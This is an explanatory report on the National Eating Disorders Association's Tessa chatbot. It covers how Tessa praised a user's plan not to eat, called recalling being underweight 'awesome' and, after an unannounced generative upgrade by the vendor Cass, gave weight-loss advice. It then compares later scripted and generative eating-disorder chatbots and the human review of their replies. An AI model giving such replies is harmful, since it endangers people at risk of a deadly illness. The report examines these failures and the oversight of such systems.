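On 23 June 2023, NEDA announced that its new chief executive would be Doreen Marshall, a psychologist who had worked in suicide prevention. She took over on 10 July, less than six weeks after NEDA took the chatbot down. The evidence suggests that Thompson did not lose her job because of Tessa. NEDA's *The National Eating Disorders Association Announces Dr. Doreen Marshall* (2023) describes a national search by a recruitment firm, with several rounds of interviews, which would have been hard to fit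 into the three and a half weeks between the takedown and the announcement. Sankaran had also described Thompson as the interim chief. The announcement does not mention Tessa.

Marshall was still in charge in November 2025, according to NEDA's *Meet Our Team* page. By May 2026 NEDA listed Jessica Scheer, previously its chief operating officer, as chief executive. Scheer had rejoined the organization in March 2023, the month NEDA announced the end of the helpline.

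In 2026, NEDA mostly offers information and referral. Visitors can take a free, confidential screening test, search for treatment and read educational material. Its FAQ also mentions a list of free and low-cost support, including online groups, and a community workshop program called NEDA Cares. Two of the managers on the May 2026 staff page used to work on the helpline and now manage the screening tool, the treatment directory and the website's content. None of these services lets a person talk to someone at NEDA the same day.

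*National Eating Disorder Association (NEDA)*, a University of North Carolina page for students and staff, notes that NEDA's helpline has closed and recommends the National Alliance for Eating Disorders for free telephone support. Licensed therapists who specialize in eating disorders run the Alliance's line, whereas NEDA had relied largely on volunteers.

The National Alliance for Eating Disorders also took over NEDA's old helpline number, so anyone who dials it now reaches the Alliance. In *Helpline Acquisition & Expanded Services* (November 2023), the Alliance reported 75% more calls than a year earlier. Some of the increase probably came from people trying to reach NEDA.

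## How a scripted chatbot came to give diet advice

After Tessa's developers tested the chatbot, Cass, the company that ran it, added a feature that could compose new answers. In May 2023, NEDA's spokesperson and Tessa's lead developer told reporters that the chatbot could not depart from its script, which had been true of the version the developers tested. The developers had also found the scripted version praising a user who planned not to eat.

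### How a fixed reply can do harm

The developers found that failure by reading transcripts. Chan and colleagues report that 2,409 people sent the chatbot 52,129 comments between September 2019 and May 2020, and that it sent about 105,000 messages in return. From December 2019, seven members of the team divided the transcripts among themselves each month and brought any wrong-looking replies to a weekly meeting.

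At one point in the course, Tessa asked users to set a small healthy-eating goal before their next conversation. One user wrote, "Don't eat." Tessa responded with a suggestion to "pat yourself on the back for doing this hard work."

The program had worked as programmed. Whoever wrote the praise had presumably expected answers like "eat breakfast", and the program sent the stored line without checking whether the goal was healthy. The danger came only from combining a harmless question with harmless praise, so an expert could approve every line of the script and still miss the problem.

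The team changed the reply to "Thanks for taking the time to think about this", which no longer endorsed the user's goal. But Tessa still continued with the course, and Chan and colleagues acknowledged that the new reply did not address the user's plan to stop eating. To address it, the program would have had to recognize that the answer was dangerous.

X2AI's algorithm could not reliably judge the tone of a message. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones." Tessa called it "awesome" that the user could recall such a moment. The team tried to address this by matching replies to the tone of the user's answer, but this answer described a happy memory, so its tone was arguably positive. The algorithm also made simpler mistakes. It once classified "No, sorry" as a yes, and Tessa replied "Great!"

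Reviewing transcripts did help. After making many changes, the team read another 26,305 lines of user comments from 10 March 2020 onward and found only a few minor errors. The reviewers decided for themselves what counted as a problem, without a scoring guide.

The developers also had to deal with software they had not written. Chan and colleagues called Tessa a hybrid partly because X2AI's wider platform supplied some of its functions. Particular words or symbols triggered these functions. When one user, asked how to respond to negative talk about bodies, suggested changing the subject, the program treated this as a command to leave the conversation. The team switched off most of these functions but kept the crisis module. Repairs could also cause new faults. After the team added a system-wide reminder in January 2020, some users could not unsubscribe.

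Chan and colleagues therefore advised developers to keep reviewing transcripts even after a program is "finalized", because any later change might introduce new problems. They published that advice in January 2022, the month before Tessa appeared on NEDA's website.

### The 2022 upgrade

The scripted Tessa was bad at answering questions. If a user asked something the script did not cover, it replied that it was still learning and steered the user back to the course. Cass seems to have intended its upgrade to address this weakness. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told Michigan Public that a 2022 "systems upgrade" had included an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), Cass introduced the feature across its chatbots, and Tessa received it some time after launching in February.

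Experts could read everything Tessa might send from a script, even if a reply sometimes did not suit the user's message. They could test samples of generated answers and set limits, but nobody could guarantee that an expert had read a given answer before a user saw it. The Journal added that generated answers are harder to audit because they have no clear origin.

Rauws told the Journal that the feature drew only on authoritative sources and that its answers came with disclaimers. He told The New York Times that Cass had also restricted Tessa to specific topics.

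The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) notes that Tessa's weekly weight-loss target could be considered generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health. A model that relied entirely on reputable health advice could therefore have recommended the same target to people it could harm, because a list of approved sources does not specify when to withhold their advice.

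It is less clear why Tessa used the new feature in some conversations and not in others. Chan and colleagues mention that X2AI's platform already had a function for responding to questions, which a question mark could trigger. If Cass upgraded that function, Tessa's answers could have changed without anyone editing the course. This would also fit Tessa's behavior in May 2023, when it did not address a Gizmodo reporter's statement "I hate my body" but answered Maxwell's questions at length. This explanation is a guess, because the developers had switched off most of the platform's functions during their study, and Cass does not appear to have explained how the version on NEDA's website worked.

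Cass told the Journal that many of the visitors drawn by the news coverage had asked Tessa about weight loss and healthy eating. People taking the course would have had less reason to ask such questions, so the problem had probably existed for months before the new visitors exposed it over the holiday weekend.

According to the Journal's earlier article, Thompson's 0.1% figure is based on 25,000 messages, all from the Memorial Day weekend, of which Cass identified about 25 as harmful. The figure therefore does not measure how often Tessa gave such advice in the months before, when the feature was already running.

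### What Cass, NEDA and the developers said

Rauws's explanation changed within about a week. Just after NEDA took Tessa down, Thompson told TheWrap that Rauws had said Cass was "still trying to determine how a closed system" had delivered the advice. When the Journal asked him whether Cass had added AI to Tessa, he said that the company used AI to understand what users typed and that some of its chatbots were generative, but he did not say whether Tessa was one of them. By 7 June he had told the newspaper that Tessa was generative and that Cass had acted within its contract with NEDA.

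Thompson said that NEDA had known nothing about the change. "We were not consulted about that and we did not authorize that," she told the Journal. She told Michigan Public that NEDA would not have approved it. She told TheWrap that Cass had agreed to run Body Positive with "zero opportunity for generative programming". On 4 June she told The New York Times that NEDA was still waiting for Cass to explain how the content had got into "a closed program".

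Fitzsimmons-Craft said that her team's version could send only prewritten responses, because the team knew that AI "isn't ready for this population". The 2022 paper, published before the dispute over blame, supports her account of the design. But the team also proposed in it that, if the scripted chatbot proved effective, the next step would be to use its conversations to build an AI-driven one. According to the Journal, Fitzsimmons-Craft had not been involved in Tessa's recent development, so her assurance that it couldn't go off script described an older program.

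The best-supported part of this account is that Tessa had a generative feature. Rauws admitted this although it reflected badly on his company, and Fitzsimmons-Craft separately concluded that Tessa's answers to Maxwell looked AI-generated. Nobody has published a log tracing those answers to the feature, but it explains them better than any alternative.

The evidence on whether Cass had permission for the upgrade is much weaker. Neither side appears to have published the contract, so we have only Rauws's word that it covered the upgrade and Thompson's that NEDA received no notice. These claims could both be true if the contract let Cass update its software without asking. But Thompson also told TheWrap that the arrangement ruled out generative AI, which conflicts with Rauws's account.

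Even if the contract allowed the upgrade, Cass had good reason to ask NEDA first. The upgrade changed how the program answered people at risk of a deadly illness, and the safeguards Rauws described to reporters did not include having eating-disorder clinicians test the new answers. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, a commentary from August 2023, points out that researchers cannot assume a chatbot's trial results will hold after an upgrade. Tessa's trial had tested the scripted version, so its results did not cover the program NEDA offered from 2022.

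NEDA's ignorance is only a partial excuse, because its own partners had recommended regular reviews. These would not have cost much. The developers spent at most 60 hours over six months reading more than 150,000 messages, not counting time spent on meetings and repairs. At that speed, one person could read 25,000 messages in about ten hours. NEDA paid nothing for Cass's service, so it could perhaps have paid for reviews.

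### Complaints before May 2023

NEDA had at least one clear warning. In October 2022 it passed on Ostroff's screenshots, which showed Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks such as fruit over an "unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Ostroff objected that this encouraged "diet culture", and Michigan Public reports that the wording quickly disappeared.

The screenshots show what Tessa wrote but not who was responsible for it. Rauws said that the advice was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said that her team had not written it and that it was not part of their original program. Both may be right, because Cass's platform also ran a general mental-health chatbot, and the line could have come from a script written for ordinary users. The quick removal fits that explanation, since a company can easily delete a stored line. But Cass had introduced the generative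 feature at some point that year, so a generated answer remains possible.

Ostroff thought it made no difference to readers whether such advice came from a script or a language model. She was right, but it matters a great deal for fixing the problem. Deleting a bad line from a script stops the program from sending it again, but a language model can give the same advice in different words.

Rauws told Michigan Public that there was a second warning in early 2023, when NEDA notified Cass of an answer from the generative feature that fell outside NEDA's guidelines. He said Cass dealt with it right away. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. Rauws, the only source for this account, would not give details, citing the privacy of the user involved.

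If it is true, it counts against Cass as well as NEDA. NEDA would have seen an answer that its experts had not written, though its staff might not have realized that a language model had produced it. Cass would have known that the feature could break NEDA's guidelines and kept it running. Rauws's description of Tessa as a "closed system" a few months later would also be odd, assuming Thompson quoted him correctly.

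A less serious problem appeared that spring, when Faith Fischetti, a helpline volunteer, asked Tessa questions she often got from callers. She told KFF Health News that it "gave links and resources that were completely unrelated". Under the developers' script, Tessa would normally have replied that it had no answer. Her experience suggests that some other part of the software was responding, though not necessarily the generative feature.

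Thompson nevertheless told the Journal that 5,200 people had used Tessa before the holiday weekend without complaints to NEDA, but Ostroff's screenshots contradict her. Thompson told The New York Times that these people had used the chatbot over the previous 15 months, so her higher total probably didn't include participants in the developers' earlier studies.

### Scripted and generative chatbots since Tessa

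Many people in the field concluded that scripted chatbots are safe for people with eating disorders and generative ones are not. Some reference works are still unclear about the facts behind that conclusion. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (Linardon, 2026) calls Tessa a "rule-based chatbot" when describing its withdrawal, even though Cass had acknowledged the generative feature three years earlier.

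The best trial of a scripted chatbot for people who already have an eating disorder was done in Australia. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) tested ED ESSI, a program that delivers a single 30-minute session. Clinicians and former patients helped design it and considered a rule-based approach the safest. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people waiting for treatment to the chatbot and 30 to information sheets on the same topics, a stricter comparison than the waiting list in Tessa's trial.

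Over three months, the chatbot group's average score for eating-disorder symptoms fell from 4.0 to 3.1 on a scale of 0 to 6, while the other group's fell from 4.0 to 3.7. By then, 28 of the chatbot users had started treatment, compared with 21 of the others, so treatment may explain some of the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because the chatbot group had already improved more after one month, when almost equal numbers had started treatment.

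The trial provides less evidence about harm. Sharp and colleagues reported no adverse events, and the chatbot's risk alert went off once, which the user said was an accident. But the trial excluded patients at high medical or psychiatric risk. Even if 30 people use a program once and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as about one in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level.

JEM, another rule-based chatbot, has had many more users but has been tested much less rigorously. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey with no control group, answered by 230 people who chose to respond during two six-month periods when the chatbot had about 8,200 sessions. More than half had used JEM because they thought they might have an eating disorder, and over 90% found the information they wanted.

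Users reported no adverse events, but they were anonymous, so the researchers could not follow up with them. The survey also did not measure eating-disorder symptoms, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not assessed every safety outcome. The lack of reports offers only limited reassurance, since Thompson had offered much the same reassurance about Tessa. When JEM cannot match a message, it sensibly tells the user that it is a simple bot, directs them to its buttons and gives crisis contacts.

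The strongest evidence for generative chatbots comes from a trial of Therabot that Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published in 2025. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the effect on weight concerns after four weeks as d = 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 1.37). That is about four times the effect in Tessa's trial, though the estimate is imprecise. Linardon points out that the group at high risk of an eating disorder, like Tessa's participants, did not have an established disorder.

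Heinz's team measured harm more directly than the JEM survey did. Staff checked every reply after Therabot sent it and contacted the participant if it was inappropriate. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot's replies, for instance when it gave medical advice.

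About 100 participants sent Therabot an average of 260 messages each, or some 26,000 in total. That is one correction for every 2,000 messages, whereas Cass counted one harmful message in every 1,000 on Tessa's last weekend. The comparison is rough because the two teams had different standards and many of Tessa's visitors that weekend were testing it. Therabot, a generative chatbot with good trial results, also made mistakes, but a major difference was that Dartmouth's staff were looking for them, while Tessa's users had to report them on Instagram. A correction still arrives only after the user has read the bad advice, and Heinz said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that researchers still needed to quantify the risks of generative AI in mental health.

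Error rates also depend heavily on what people ask. Linardon describes a generative program built to advise parents and other caregivers of young people with anorexia. Raters reviewed its answers to 477 invented questions, all on difficult subjects, and judged 92% of them clinically appropriate, which leaves about 38 that were not.

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025) compares the two designs directly, although not for eating disorders. In late 2023 the researchers gave 160 adults either a generative or a rules-based version of the mental-health chatbot Woebot for two weeks. Software screened users' messages before they reached the language model and checked the model's replies before users saw them. One rule forbade medical advice and might have stopped an answer like Tessa's calorie target.

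The researchers read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke their rules. But that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.14%, which is higher than the 0.1% reported for Tessa. A reply can also be unwise without breaking a rule. When one user said only that they were "hungover", the chatbot said that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

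Tessa's developers still use scripts. *Adolescent Chatbot*, a trial registration from Washington University, describes a plan to adapt their prevention program for 400 people aged 13 to 17 who are at risk of an eating disorder but do not have one. Half get five modules over three months, and the other half wait. The trial was still recruiting on 13 May 2026, about two weeks before its planned completion date, so it offers no evidence about harm yet.

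The team is also preparing a chatbot for people who already have an eating disorder, and plans to test it on about 800 who are not in treatment. Fitzsimmons-Craft said in WashU's *Eating disorder chat tool could improve access to care* (2025) that it was rule-based and not generative "at this stage". Both programs run on software from another company, Wysa. This resembles the arrangement with Cass, in which experts wrote the conversations and a company controlled the platform. The developers will therefore need to know about any upgrade before it reaches users.
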